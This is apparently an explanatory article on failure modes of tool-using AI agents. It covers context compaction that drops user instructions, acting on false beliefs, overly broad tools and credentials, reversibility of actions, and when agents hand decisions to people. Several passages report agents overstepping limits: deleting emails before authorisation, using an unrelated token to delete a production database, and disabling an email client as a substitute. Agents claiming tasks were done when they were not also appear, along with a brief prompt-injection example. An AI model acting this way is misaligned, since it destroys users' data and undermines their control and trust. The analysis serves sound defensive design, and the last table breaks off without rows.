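Any response based on this summary alone will be wrong in one of the two histories. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the shop has already paid in one in ten of the cases that produce this summary, and that leaving a customer unpaid costs $20 in complaints and lost goodwill. Always paying then costs an average of $4.50 per case in duplicate refunds, while never paying costs $18. Paying is the better guess, but the shop would still pay one customer in ten twice. A more capable model might estimate the odds more accurately, but it would still have to look at the order to determine whether the shop had already paid.

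Aliasing can also happen without compaction. If the payment provider's confirmation is lost, the agent sees the same error whether or not the refund went through, and its record never included the outcome.

### The deleted emails

Short records contribute to several failures that a customer might find hard to tell apart. An agent can lose an instruction and do something its user had ruled out. It can act on a false belief, meaning a statement in its record or output that doesn't match the outside system. It can also report that it has completed a task when it hasn't, as agents in *Agents of Chaos* sometimes did. These failures need different checks, because restoring a lost instruction won't correct a false belief about a payment, and an agent with correct information about the payment may still describe it wrongly to the customer.

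Summer Yue, who works on AI alignment at Meta, wrote on X that an OpenClaw agent had deleted emails from her inbox in February 2026 (reproduced in Willison, 2026). She had asked the agent to suggest what to archive or delete and had added "don't action until I tell you to". The workflow had worked for weeks on a test inbox (Fortune, 2026). She wrote that her real inbox was so large that it triggered compaction, during which the agent lost her original instruction.

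This explanation comes from Yue herself, and she was unsure about part of it. Another user suggested that the agent might have had standing instructions to be proactive. Yue replied that she had deleted all such instructions she could find but might have missed something, according to Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*.

Compaction also doesn't explain everything in her screenshots. Over about three minutes, she sent the agent several messages telling it to stop, but it kept deleting, and she finally ran to the computer to stop it. The earlier loss of her instruction can't explain why the agent didn't stop, because these messages were new. Perhaps the software didn't pass them to the model while a series of commands was running.

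Wang and colleagues tested whether compaction could produce such a failure. They gave an agent tools to list, read and delete emails, and asked it to suggest deletions but not to delete anything until told to. Once the history exceeded 100,000 tokens, the software compacted it, and a scripted message prompted the agent to continue but did not authorise any deletions. In 100 sessions, the agent never deleted an email before compaction. It deleted emails after compaction in 30 sessions, and in 28 of those the summary had omitted the instruction to wait.

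The instruction survived in 25 of the 100 summaries. The agent deleted emails without authorisation in 28 of the 75 sessions that lost the instruction (37%) and in 2 of the 25 that kept it (8%). When the researchers repeated the instruction in the first message after compaction, the agent still deleted emails in 13 of 100 sessions. The summaries may also have changed the task. In the paper's example session, the summary turned a request for suggestions into a task to delete promotional emails and spam. The experiment makes Yue's explanation plausible, although it can't confirm what happened in her inbox.

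### The missing folder

In July 2025, product manager Anuraag Gupta lost files while using Gemini CLI, a Google coding agent that runs commands on the user's computer. The agent seems to have caused the loss by acting on a false assumption about the state of that computer. According to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1178*, the agent reportedly tried to create a folder, failed, and proceeded as if the folder existed. Its next commands, meant to move files into the folder, overwrote all but one of them.

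WinBuzzer's *Google's Gemini CLI Deletes User Files, Confesses "Catastrophic" Failure* (2025) reports Gupta's explanation of how this could happen. Because no folder had that name, the computer treated it as a new name for the file. The first move renamed one file, and each later move gave another file the same name, replacing the previous one, until only the last file remained.

The technical cause is less certain than the loss. In its final message, preserved in a copy of a Hacker News discussion on frontpage, the agent wrote that the command to create the folder "likely failed silently". The model wrote that message after the damage, from the text in its context, so it isn't independent evidence. Gupta warned that he knew almost nothing about the Windows command line and had written his analysis with the help of AI. Still, according to both his account and the agent's message, the agent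 treated failed commands as successful.

Neither account mentions compaction, and a longer memory would not have helped an agent whose record was wrong from the start. Listing the new folder before moving anything would have shown that it didn't exist. The refund agent makes the same kind of mistake if it calls the refund tool, receives an ambiguous reply, and tells the customer her money is on its way.

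### Which instructions survive compaction

In a larger test, Wang and colleagues wrote 15 instructions limiting how an agent works and inserted each into 150 long histories, drawn equally from chats, sessions with tools, and research tasks. The compactors kept 17% of the instructions on average. Retention depended heavily on the length of the history. In the sessions with tools, it was about 90% at 10,000 tokens and fell as the histories grew towards 100,000. GPT-5.4-mini, the best compactor tested, kept between 6.7% and 98% of the instructions, depending on the setting.

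An inserted instruction may be unusually easy to lose because it has little to do with the text around it, so the researchers also examined 126 constraints that programmers had written into real requests for code changes. No compactor kept more than 28.6% of them.

Chen tested whether agents still follow a rule after compaction shortens their record of the session. Each session began with a rule, such as a ban on purchases above $100, continued with ordinary work, and ended with a request that broke the rule. Across seven models and nine tasks, the agents never broke the rule while it was still fully visible to them. After a single compaction, they broke it in 30% of sessions. When they were given no rule, they carried out the request in 47% of sessions.

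The losses mainly affected rules that a model would have no reason to follow unless told to. Compaction raised violations by 50 percentage points for company policies, including 43 points for the spending limit, but by only 6 for general safety norms such as not revealing a customer's social security number. A shop's 30-day limit on damage claims is a company policy, so if it drops out of the refund agent's context, nothing in the model's training will supply it. The $100 approval threshold is safer because the software enforces it.

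The model that wrote the summary mattered more than the model that acted on it. GLM-5.1 broke company rules in 7% of sessions when it worked from its own summaries and in 53% when it worked from DeepSeek's. A business that buys a better model for its agent but still uses a weaker one to write the summaries may see little improvement.

Chen deliberately made the summaries short. When they were 300 words long, 88% of them preserved the rule and agents broke it in 7% of sessions. At 15 words, 23% preserved the rule and agents broke it in 28% of sessions. An organization that allows longer summaries should therefore expect fewer violations than the headline 30%.

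Ordinary performance tests can miss the problem. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (2026) found that for models with context windows of a million tokens, task scores barely changed when the software forced compaction at 160,000 to 380,000 tokens. But in real sessions between users and coding agents, compaction dropped instructions about how to work and what to leave alone six times more often than it dropped specifications of what to build. A summary that leaves out "don't touch the billing code" can still contain everything the agent needs to finish the job. Likewise, a shop that counts only closed claims wouldn't notice that its agent had stopped asking for photographs.

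A larger window postpones compaction, but an instruction can lose its influence while it is still in the window. Chen cites a 2026 study by Gamage in which agents broke prohibitions more often as the conversation grew longer. Work on context rot by Hong, Troynikov and Huber in 2025 also concerns text still in the window. Chen checked for this effect by giving GLM-5.1 an uncompressed history of 5,900 tokens, and the model never broke the rule. This result rules out length as the cause at 5,900 tokens, but it is weak evidence about a history of 500,000.

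### Ten compactions

Most of these experiments measured the effect of one compaction, while a long session may involve many. Suppose an instruction survives each compaction with probability 0.95. If the losses are independent, it survives two with probability 0.95² ≈ 0.90 and ten with probability 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.60. By the fourteenth compaction, it is more likely to be lost than kept.

The assumption of independence is doubtful, because some instructions are easier to lose than others. If half survive each compaction with probability 0.99 and the other half with probability 0.91, the average chance of surviving the first compaction is still 0.95. But the average chance of surviving all ten is about 0.65 rather than 0.60, because durable instructions make up a growing share of those that remain. This does little to help the shop, because about 90% of the durable instructions survive all ten compactions,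 compared with 39% of the fragile ones, and Chen's results suggest that the fragile ones include the shop's own policies.

Successive summaries can also make losses more likely. The first summary might weaken "Never refund without a photograph" to "photographs requested where possible", which might then look too minor to include in the second. However, a lost instruction sometimes returns. Wang and colleagues noticed that agents occasionally restated a constraint while working, which gave the compactor another chance to keep it.

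*Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* tested repeated compactions and found that rules dropped out more often as compactions accumulated. This supports the calculation's prediction that losses grow, but not the exact rate. The starting figure of 0.95 may also be too high. With the 88% survival that Chen found for the longest summaries, and the same assumption of independence, 28% of instructions would survive ten compactions.

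### What a short record prevents

Forgetting limits how long an error can persist. Suppose the refund agent misreads an angry email and concludes that the customer is probably committing fraud. If that conclusion exists only in the current context, it affects one claim and disappears when the case closes. If the agent writes it to a durable file, it may count against her in every later claim, and the email that would expose the misreading may no longer be available.

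An error in the agent's general notes would affect more people. An OpenClaw agent can edit all of its workspace files, including its operating instructions. If the refund agent could do the same and wrote "broken goods no longer need a photograph" after one unusual case, the software would give the model that sentence for every customer. At 50 claims a day, the error would reach 350 claims in a week.

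A short record gives this protection only if it leaves out the error. Compaction can just as easily keep a wrong conclusion and discard the evidence against it. If the summary wrongly records that both lamps arrived cracked, and the customer's original message is no longer available, the agent is less likely to correct the mistake than it was before compaction.

How long the agent should keep information therefore depends on the kind of information, so a single setting for how much it remembers isn't enough. The agent should keep records of payments, promises and the shop's rules for as long as they can affect a claim, because losing them causes duplicate refunds and broken commitments. It should delete its guesses about a customer's honesty or mood when the case ends, unless a person has confirmed them.

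### Durable logs

A durable log is a record outside the context window that compaction can't shorten. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* tested a version in which the software wrote the whole context to a file before each compaction. This kept all the information on disk but did not consistently improve on ordinary summaries. An agent has little reason to search a file for an instruction when nothing in its summary suggests that the instruction exists.

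Having the software put rules back into the context automatically works better than relying on the agent to look them up. Chen's method, which does this after every compaction, reduced violations to 0% in the main experiment and added only about 47 tokens. Wang and colleagues used a separate program to extract the user's constraints and attach them to each summary, which retained more than 90% of them. Telling the compactor to preserve constraints helped less, and retention stayed below 40% in the many-turn chats.

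The word "memory" can refer to text in the conversation history or to files stored outside it. VelvetShark, a guide by one of OpenClaw's maintainers, advises users to put lasting rules in files because files survive compaction and instructions typed in conversation don't. In Chen's tests, compaction raised violations by 45 points when the rule came from a memory entry in the compacted history, but violations did not increase when the rule was in the preserved system message. A rule stored in a file is protected only as long as the software keeps reading the file back in. Even then, the model may not follow the rule, and the guide recommends permission gates and tool restrictions for real safety.

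For payments, the software should write the log. It can add one line before it calls the refund tool and another when the provider replies. After compaction, the agent can tell from a logged reply that the refund went through. If only the first line is there, the outcome is unknown, and it isn't safe to pay again or tell the customer she has her money until the provider has confirmed the outcome. If the model wrote these lines, it could omit the same payment from both the log and the summary.

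### Checking the outside system

After each write (any action that changes something outside the agent), the software can read the result back. In Gupta's case, a check after the command to create the folder would have come in time to save every file. The refund agent's software can look up the payment before the confirmation email is sent. This lookup also distinguishes the two histories in the aliasing example, because the payment provider's records differ even though the agent's summaries are identical.

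The timing of a check matters when one action makes many changes. In *Agent bulk rename destroyed 883 files*, a report on the forum of the code editor Cursor, a user described an agent-written script that was meant to rename files but overwrote them. The user complained that the agent had not checked the number of files or looked for duplicate names, either before or after running the script. A check afterwards would only have shown how many files were lost, but comparing the planned names beforehand would have revealed duplicates, a sign that one file was about to replace another.

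A check is also only as reliable as the tool that performs it. A user on Google's developer forum reported in *grep_search returns false 0 results with absolute file paths* that a coding agent's search tool returned no results whenever it received a file's full path. The agent then acted as if existing code wasn't there, and sometimes destroyed it. For a refund agent, "no refunds found" could mean that the shop hasn't paid, that the search failed, or that the provider hasn't yet recorded a payment made seconds ago. A well-designed tool returns an error when the search fails. To allow for recording delays, the software can wait and check again before allowing another payment.

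The payment system can also refuse duplicates. If the software gives each approved refund a unique number and the provider accepts each number only once, a repeated request for the cracked lamp won't issue a second refund, even if the agent's summary omits the first. The number has to be based on the order and the item, because a new number for each attempt would let the second $45 refund through.

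## Why a few tools can still cause large losses

If the payment provider accepts each refund number only once, the refund agent can't pay twice for the same lamp. It can still refund the wrong order or send one customer's address to another. The number of tools, three in this case, is a poor measure of what the agent can affect, which depends on how broad each tool is, how the tools combine and what their credentials permit. The size of a loss also depends on whether anyone can undo the action.

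### One tool or forty

A command shell, which is a program that carries out typed instructions, is a single tool, but an agent with one can read and delete files, install software and send requests to other machines. OWASP's *LLM06:2025 Excessive Agency*, guidance from a software security non-profit, gives the example of an application that needs to write output to a file. If the developer provides a shell for this, the application can also run any other command. A tool that only writes files would do the same job without that danger.

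An agent with forty tools that each read one kind of record has much less reach than an agent with only a shell. A developer who replaces the shell with ten narrow tools gives the agent more tools but less reach.

*Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI* (Safin and Balta, 2026), a paper on agents in regulated settings such as public administration, uses "agency" for something close to reach. It defines agency as what a system can perceive and affect, given its tools and available information. Under this definition, a new tool adds agency only if it expands what the agent can accomplish for the task at hand, so a second way of looking up the same orders adds none. The definition is sensible for judging whether an agent can do its job, but too narrow for estimating losses, because a tool can do damage unrelated to the task. The paper does advise developers to remove or restrict tools that exceed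 what the task requires.

### Harmless actions in sequence

The refund agent's tools can cause problems when the agent passes the result of one tool to another or uses the same tool repeatedly, even though each tool seems safe on its own. An order lookup changes nothing, an email moves no money, and a refund above $100 needs staff approval.

| Sequence | Why each action seems harmless | Result |
|---|---|---|
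| Look up an order, then email its details to the person asking | Staff do both all day | A stranger learns where a customer lives |
| Refund five $95 lamps from one order, one at a time | Each payment is below $100 and has its own refund number | The shop pays $475 and no one approves it |
| Email a promise of a replacement, then refund $45 | Either would settle the claim | The customer gets a new lamp and her money |

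The second row shows that the approval threshold limits each payment but not the total. If the agent handles 50 claims a day and pays up to $100 on each, it can pay out $5,000 a day without approval. The shop could have the software add up all refunds on an order, and all refunds in a day, and compare each total with a limit. The problem in the first row is harder to fix, because customers need emails about their orders and no rule about either tool alone can separate a proper email from a leak.

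### One credential

Suppose a customer with a broken lamp mistypes her order number and enters one belonging to a stranger who bought a $95 mirror last week. If the lookup tool's credential can read only the orders of the customer in the conversation, the lookup returns nothing and the agent has to ask her for the number again.

If the credential can read every order in the shop, the lookup succeeds. The agent may fail to notice that the order is for a mirror, refund $95 to the stranger's card, and email the customer a confirmation that includes the stranger's name and address. The model, the tools and the typing mistake are the same in both cases, but with the broader credential the mistake leads to a wrong payment and a breach of privacy instead of a failed lookup.

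OWASP describes this pattern, in which a tool that should act for one user connects with a "generic high-privileged identity". It recommends that tools act with that user's permissions, limited to the minimum they need. The shop's software therefore has to establish who the customer is before the agent starts work. The agent can't do that reliably from an email, because anyone can type someone else's name.

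### Functions, permissions and autonomy

OWASP defines "excessive agency" as the weakness that lets a model's mistaken or manipulated output cause damage. It attributes the weakness to one or more of three causes: functions the application doesn't need, permissions it doesn't need, and too much freedom to take high-impact actions without approval.

One example is an assistant that summarises a person's email, using a plug-in that can also send messages. An attacker sends the person an email with hidden instructions, a technique known as prompt injection, that make the assistant search the inbox for sensitive information and forward it to the attacker. A plug-in that can only read mail would prevent this, as would a login with read-only access or a rule that the user must press "send" on every message. Any one of these is enough because the attack needs a sending function, permission to send,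 and no user check.

The shop could apply the same fixes to its address leak by removing addresses from the lookup results, narrowing the credential, or having staff read every email. Removing full addresses would rarely stop the agent from settling a claim, but staff who read every email would spend hours on harmless ones.

The first two causes increase an agent's reach, and the third increases its autonomy. None of them concerns whether anyone can reverse the agent's actions. OWASP does list logging and rate limits as ways to reduce damage, though not to prevent it. A rate limit restricts how many actions an agent can take in a given time, so it would help the shop if its agent issued hundreds of mistaken refunds, but not if a single action caused the whole loss.

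### When a tool is missing

Taking a tool away can increase the loss if the agent uses a cruder one instead. Suppose the shop builds a refund tool that can refund only whole orders. An agent handling a valid $45 claim for one of two lamps can then refund either $90, twice what the customer is owed, or nothing. In *Agents of Chaos*, an agent that had no tool for deleting an email disabled its email client instead.

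A model can make such a substitution without intending to break a rule. The request is still in its context window, the direct route has failed, and using another tool looks like progress. Anthropic reported in October 2026 that models given impossible tasks may adopt unintended strategies to reach their goals, according to Observator News' *Un sezon întreg al unui reality-show, pierdut înainte de premieră*. A task can be impossible because the developer left out the tool it requires.

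Removing a tool is therefore safest when no remaining tool can roughly replace it. The refund agent can't write to customers without its email tool. But an agent with a shell can still delete files after losing its file-deletion tool, and the shell also lets it delete whole folders.

### Whether anyone can undo the action

A member of staff approves a $300 refund, and the next day the shop discovers that the claim was false. The approval doesn't make the money any easier to recover. Safin and Balta distinguish more generally between approval, which is part of the design of the agent's autonomy, and reversibility, which is a property of the action and depends on how the tool works and how much money or effort it takes in practice to undo the result. Approval makes a mistake less likely, but the loss from a mistake is smaller if the action can be reversed.

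One scale ranks agency on five levels. At level 1 the model only reasons over text it is given, and at level 2 it uses safe local tools. At level 3 it can read outside sources but change nothing. At level 4 it can make changes that are easy to undo, such as drafts and pending records. At level 5 it can make changes that are hard to undo, such as payments and final submissions. A refund agent with three tools reaches level 5, while an agent with forty read-only tools stays at level 3.

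Email is harder to classify by reversibility. Safin and Balta describe an agent in a public-sector organisation that sorts incoming documents and emails each one to the responsible unit. They put its emails at level 4 because the people who receive a misdirected document can correct the error. The refund agent emails customers, and if it promises $400 by mistake or includes a stranger's address, no one can take the email back. Because the same email tool can be reversible in one setting but not another, a developer has to classify the action together with its recipient and contents.

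A developer can also make an action more reversible. In one method, which Safin and Balta call write staging, the agent writes to a draft or pending layer, and the change becomes final only when it is promoted. The shop could hold every refund for 48 hours before sending the money, although honest customers would wait two days longer.

A delay helps only if someone notices the mistake in time. Let *q* be the chance of that, *u* the cost of undoing the action and *L* the loss if nobody undoes it. The average cost of a mistake is then:

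cost per mistake = *qu* + (1 − *q*)*L*

In an example with invented numbers, permanently losing a deleted database would cost a shop $100,000, while restoring it would cost $500. Customers complain within minutes, so *q* is 0.95 and the delay reduces the average cost from $100,000 to $5,475. A $45 refund overpayment costs $2 to cancel, but customers seldom complain when they are about to receive too much money, so *q* is perhaps 0.1 and the delay reduces the average cost only from $45 to $40.70. The shop would need to check pending refunds itself.

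### The PocketOS deletion

PocketOS makes software that car rental companies use for reservations, payments and vehicle tracking. On 24 April 2026, a coding agent deleted the company's production database, the live one that customers depended on, according to Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'*. The company's founder, Jer Crane, published an account on X, *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*.

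Crane was using Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, running Claude Opus 4.6, which he stressed was Anthropic's flagship model. The agent was doing a routine task in the staging environment, a separate copy of the system for testing, when it ran into a credential mismatch. It tried to fix the problem by deleting a volume, a unit of storage, at PocketOS's cloud provider, Railway.

To do so, the agent needed an API token, a string of characters that lets whoever presents it give instructions to Railway's systems. It found one in a file unrelated to its task. Crane had created the token to add and remove web domains and didn't know that it could also delete volumes. The agent sent a single volumeDelete request, which deleted the production data. According to Crane, the deletion took nine seconds and Railway's system didn't ask for confirmation.

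The backups vanished too, and the newest one Crane could find elsewhere was three months old. The next day, a Saturday, people arrived to collect cars from rental companies that had no record of their bookings. Crane spent the day helping the companies rebuild their reservations from payment histories, calendars and emails.

### What other sources confirm

In Railway's own account, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab confirms that the agent found a token on the user's machine and used it to call volumeDelete on a production volume, and that the deletion ran immediately. Railway's web dashboard already gave users 48 hours to undo the same action, but its API didn't. Railway had little to gain by admitting this, so this part of the story is well supported.

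A Railway employee had explained in *Postgress volume lost*, a thread on the company's support forum, that deletion through the API was immediate and permanent, and that the 48-hour window applied only to deletions through the dashboard. The employee was replying to a customer who lost a volume on 13 April.

Crane is the main source for the rest of the sequence, including the staging task, the credential mismatch and the claim that nobody asked for a deletion. Abdelwahab repeats that no one told the agent to delete a database, but Railway's systems would have received the request, not the conversation that led to it. OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026) and the AI Incident Database summarise press coverage, much of which retells Crane's post, so they add no new evidence.

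Crane and Abdelwahab disagreed about the token. Crane wrote that Railway's tokens had no scopes and that every one was "effectively root", with unlimited power. Abdelwahab replied that tokens could be limited to a workspace, a project or an environment within a project, but that this one had access to the whole account. He conceded that the process for creating a token didn't make the right choice obvious. Crane was apparently wrong that no scopes existed, but he still had a point. Limiting a token to one project doesn't limit it to domain changes, and a project token with access to production might have deleted the same volume.

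They also disagree about the backups. Crane, citing Railway's documentation, wrote that they were stored in the volume, so they were gone too. According to Abdelwahab, the deletion made them look unavailable, and Railway also kept separate disaster backups at another site.

Reports of the recovery also conflict. The Indian Express article *‘No warning, no confirmation’* reported on 28 April that PocketOS had restored a partial backup and that large gaps remained, and Techzine wrote that the company could not fully recover the data from recent months. Abdelwahab later said that the customer had all its data back. Tom's Hardware described the recovery as "apparently in full" and quoted a message from Crane saying that Railway had recovered the data. The reports of missing data most likely describe the days before Railway recovered it, by which time the rental companies had already lost a Saturday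 of normal operations.

Railway has since changed the API. According to Railway's *Undoable volume deletes* (2026), anyone who deletes a volume through it now has 48 hours to undo the deletion. The agent can still access everything it could before, but one of its most damaging actions is now reversible.

### The "confession"

After the deletion, Crane asked the agent to explain its action. The agent replied that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging, hadn't checked, and had broken every principle it was given. Crane presented this as a written confession, and many headlines did the same.

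The reply came after the damage, like Gemini CLI's message about the lost files, so it doesn't establish the cause. By then the model's context included the deletion, the rules and a question from an upset user, and the model would likely have produced an apology listing broken rules whatever had led to the deletion. Futurism noted that Crane's account relies heavily on this self-diagnosis and is therefore "not wholly reliable".

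One of the rules the agent admitted to breaking prohibited destructive commands in git, a program for tracking versions of code. That rule did not cover what the agent did, because deleting a Railway volume is not a git operation. Another rule, against guessing, applies only if the agent was guessing.

Some of the agent's statements can be checked. A log of its tool calls would show whether it opened Railway's documentation before sending the request, but not whether it "guessed," as it claimed. To find out which conditions mattered, someone could restart the agent many times from the same point, removing the credential mismatch in some runs and the token in others, and count the deletions. Wang and colleagues used repeated sessions in this way to study the deleted emails.

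### The deleted television season

A similar story from October 2026 lacks the evidence to count as a second case. The Swedish newspaper Aftonbladet, citing unnamed sources, reported that the production company Mastiff had given an AI agent access to its server and that the agent had deleted the finished edit of a reality series, *The Challenge Sverige*. The broadcaster TV4 confirmed that the edit was gone and postponed the premiere from 22 November to 2027.

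TV4's explanation changed during the day. According to The Insider's *ИИ-агент удалил смонтированный сезон шведского реалити-шоу The Challenge*, TV4 first blamed a technical failure, then denied that an AI agent had acted on its own, and finally attributed the loss to human error at Mastiff. Mastiff's chief executive declined to comment. Digital Trends' *A TV show’s entire season was reportedly erased by an AI agent* reported that TV4's programme director did not rule out AI entirely. By 19 October, *No, AI didn't delete a Swedish reality TV series* (Priestley, 2026) reported that TV4's investigation had found human error and no involvement of AI.

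No one outside the two companies appears to have verified that finding, but no one has produced evidence that an agent was involved either. In both versions, a backup failed. The raw footage survived, so the editors can rebuild the series with months of work.

### Would a script have done the same?

Security engineers could reply that PocketOS suffered an ordinary access-control failure. Someone left a powerful token in a file, the API deleted data without confirmation, and the backups weren't clearly separate. All of this was dangerous before anyone connected an agent. Abdelwahab writes that the agent "got the same answer a CI job would have", meaning a script that automatically tests and releases software.

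The reply is right about one kind of script. If a programmer had written a script to delete old staging volumes and pasted in the production volume's identifier, the script would have sent the same request as the agent and caused the same loss. A 48-hour undo window or a narrower token protects against both the script's error and the agent's.

But Crane had created this token for managing domains. A script for that job would have called only the functions its programmer wrote into it, so it could have run for years without deleting anything, whatever the token allowed. It would have stopped with an error when it hit a credential mismatch, rather than searching other files for a different token or deleting something to fix the problem.

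A script can perform only the operations that its programmer wrote into it and its credentials permit. An agent with a shell can attempt anything its credentials permit, and that range grows whenever it finds another credential. The broad token was a flaw in either case, but a script would probably not have used the extra permissions.

The access-control argument therefore leads to the right remedies, but they become more urgent than it implies. Crane similarly concluded that the API and token system have to enforce the limits, because a prompt can't. An engineer can review a script by reading the code to see which operations it performs, but reviewing an agent with a shell means checking everything that any credential on the machine permits.

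The refund agent is closer to the script in this respect. It can only do lookups, issue refunds and send emails, and it can't find a stray token because it has no shell and can't read files. If the shop later gives it a shell to keep notes on claims, it will also be able to get at every password saved on that machine.

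## When an agent should stop and ask

Narrow tools and credentials limit the damage the refund agent can do, but they don't determine whether it should refund a lamp that arrived 33 days ago. The agent can either decide this itself or ask a member of staff. Asking helps only if the agent does so before issuing the refund and reaches someone authorized to decide.

### Stuck, uncertain or not entitled to decide

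An agent is stuck when no action it can take would advance the task. For example, if the payment provider is offline, the refund tool returns an error and the agent can't issue the refund, even if the claim is clear. Ordinary software can detect this by counting failed calls.

An agent is uncertain when it can act but may be wrong. For example, a blurred photograph from a customer might show a crack in a lamp or only a reflection. More evidence can resolve the doubt, so the agent can often handle it itself by asking the customer for a sharper picture.

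A decision belongs to someone else when they have the authority to make it or are much better placed to make it well. The refund agent could be certain of every fact in the 33-day claim, including that the customer first complained in time, and the refund tool would work. But the shop has never decided whether an unanswered complaint extends the 30-day limit, and more evidence about the lamp won't settle that question.

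On Mirsky's scale, an L3 agent differs from an L2 agent in recognising decisions that belong to someone else. Her L2 example is a vacuum cleaner that stops because it can't go on, and her L3 example is a surgical robot that hands over to the surgeon even though it could keep stitching. *Agents of Chaos*, which uses her scale, also requires an L3 agent to monitor its own limits and start the handoff, rather than get stuck and wait. Asking only when in doubt is not a reliable substitute, because a confident agent would pay the 33-day claim without asking.

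### A rule for acting or asking

Horvitz applied decision theory to a similar choice in *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (1999). His example was LookOut, a Microsoft program that read each email a user opened and estimated the probability that the user wanted to schedule a meeting. LookOut did nothing when the probability was low, asked the user when it was moderate, and when it was high, opened the calendar and tried to fill in an appointment.

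Horvitz assigned a value to each combination of what the program did and what the user wanted. An unwanted question usually does less harm than an unwanted action, but a question before a wanted action wastes a little time. Choosing the option with the highest expected value therefore produces two thresholds for the probability that the user wants the action, one between doing nothing and asking, and one between asking and acting.

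A simpler version of his method covers an agent that has settled on an action and must either take it or check with a person. Suppose the action is right with probability *p*. A right action gains *b*, and a wrong one loses *L*. Asking costs *a* but secures the right action. The expected values are:

acting = *pb* − (1 − *p*)*L*

asking = *b* − *a*

Acting is better when *pb* − (1 − *p*)*L* > *b* − *a*. Adding *L* to both sides gives *p*(*b* + *L*) > *b* + *L* − *a*. Dividing by *b* + *L* gives the rule that the agent should act only if:

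*p* > 1 − *a*/(*b* + *L*)

When the agent makes a mistake, the shop loses *L* and misses the gain *b* that the right action would have brought, so the mistake costs *b* + *L* in total. The agent should ask whenever the chance of a mistake, multiplied by *b* + *L*, exceeds the cost of a question.

Suppose each question an agent asks costs $2 in staff time. If a mistake would cost $40 in total, the agent should act without asking only when it is more than 95% likely to be right. If a mistake would cost $4,000, as it might for an agent that can cancel a hotel's bulk order, the threshold rises to 99.95%, or one mistake in 2,000.

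An agent can also lower the threshold by doing less. When LookOut couldn't identify the day of a meeting, it showed the user the whole week instead of guessing. The refund agent could record a refund as pending, so staff can still cancel it. If that cuts the total cost of a mistake from $40 to $10, the agent needs to be only 80% sure.

It is optimistic to assume that asking always leads to the right action. In *PersonaCUABench* (2026), a test of agents that operate a computer for simulated users, 9% of the users' answers conflicted with the task. Agents that received a conflicting answer scored 0.14 on average, while the other agents that asked scored 0.29. If the person's answer is right with probability *s*, the threshold becomes *s* − *a*/(*b* + *L*). If the person is right 97% of the time, the agent in the $4,000 case should act alone once it is 96.95% sure.

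The rule is a poor guide to decisions that are someone else's to make. LookOut's probability was about the user's goal, which existed whether or not the program guessed it. For the 33-day claim, the shop has no policy for the agent to discover. The agent might predict the manager's answer with 99% accuracy, but paying without asking would commit the shop to a policy that nobody had adopted. The shop can avoid this with a fixed software rule that holds every claim outside the limit for a named employee, however confident the agent is.

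### What overconfidence does to the rule

The agent can only estimate *p*. Suppose it estimates 97% when the true figure is 80%. With $40 at stake, it acts because 97% is above the threshold. Its mistakes then cost an average of $8 per case, four times the price of a question.

At $4,000, the agent would still ask if its estimate were 97%. But if it reported 99.99% in the same circumstances, it would go ahead without asking and lose an average of $800 per decision. To show with 95% confidence that the agent makes fewer than one mistake in 2,000, the shop would need about 6,000 correct decisions in a row. Few shops make that many decisions of this size, so most have little basis for trusting an estimate that high.

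*Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (Barkan, Black and Sourbut, 2025) tested how language models' estimates of their own chance of success affect their choices. The researchers offered each model a series of nine programming contracts that paid $1 for success and cost $1 for failure. The model could decline a contract, so it should have accepted only when its chance of success was above 50%. The researchers selected tasks so that each model could solve half of them, so accepting or declining every contract would earn nothing on average.

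The models' choices were roughly rational given their estimates of their chances of success, but those estimates were too high. They stayed above 50% on average even after the models had seen their repeated failures. GPT-4.1 hardly changed its behaviour, and its profit remained near zero. Claude Sonnet 3.5 learned to accept only about half the contracts and earned more through this caution, although it didn't get better at telling which tasks it could solve.

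Models are also overconfident when they judge finished work. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) had three models attempt 100 difficult coding tasks. A separate run of the same model then inspected each result and estimated the chance that it was correct. In a variant, the inspecting model had to look for bugs before giving its estimate.

| Model | Tasks solved | Average estimate after inspection | Overestimate after a search for bugs |
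|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | 73% | 26 percentage points |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 77% | 40 percentage points |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 61% | 20 percentage points |

Gemini's estimates before starting work were even higher, averaging 99%. If the full cost of a mistake is $40 and a question costs $2, Gemini would follow the rule by attempting nearly every task without asking, and it would lose about $31 per task.

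A developer can easily correct a constant overestimate by lowering all the estimates. Kaddour and colleagues found that a statistical adjustment almost eliminated the average error in GPT's estimates, but it couldn't make them much better at separating good work from bad. A randomly chosen success received a higher estimate than a randomly chosen failure only 58% of the time for GPT, 55% for Claude and 51% for Gemini, when chance would give 50%. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) notes that the practical value of confidence depends on how it guides action. After the adjustment, GPT's estimates would be close to 35% for most tasks, so GPT would ask about nearly all of them.

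Claude's confidence estimates during the work were no better as a trigger for a handoff. They fell in 97% of tasks as the work went on, but by similar amounts whether the attempt succeeded or failed. A shop that handed a task to staff whenever the estimate fell would hand over almost all of its tasks.

These results come from only 100 coding tasks, but later work finds the same tendency in other models. *Blind Spots* (2026) asked models to predict their success on command-line tasks before starting, and all of them overestimated it. GLM-5.2, the best calibrated, was 13 to 15 percentage points too high, and the much smaller Qwen3.5-9B was 38 to 41 points too high. A team that picks a small model to save money should rely even less on the agent's predictions of its own success.

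Training may help an agent recognize when to stop and ask. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) trained agents to estimate at each step whether the whole attempt would succeed, using the eventual outcomes as the correct answers. It reports that a weak agent's confidence became a reliable early signal of success or failure. Software could use that signal to decide whether to continue, check further or call a person.

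### Do agents ask when information is missing?

Estimating the chance of success is different from noticing that a task lacks a necessary fact. Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026), in *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, tested whether agents notice such gaps, using 300 tasks, half in software engineering and half in writing database queries. They removed or obscured three to five essential details in each task. One task, for example, asked for a count of "quick pit stops" in motor racing but did not define how short a quick stop is. Agents could ask questions through a tool, which returned a missing detail only if the question was about that detail.

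| Model | Database tasks, all details given | Database tasks, must ask | Software tasks, all details given | Software tasks, must ask |
|---|---|---|---|---|
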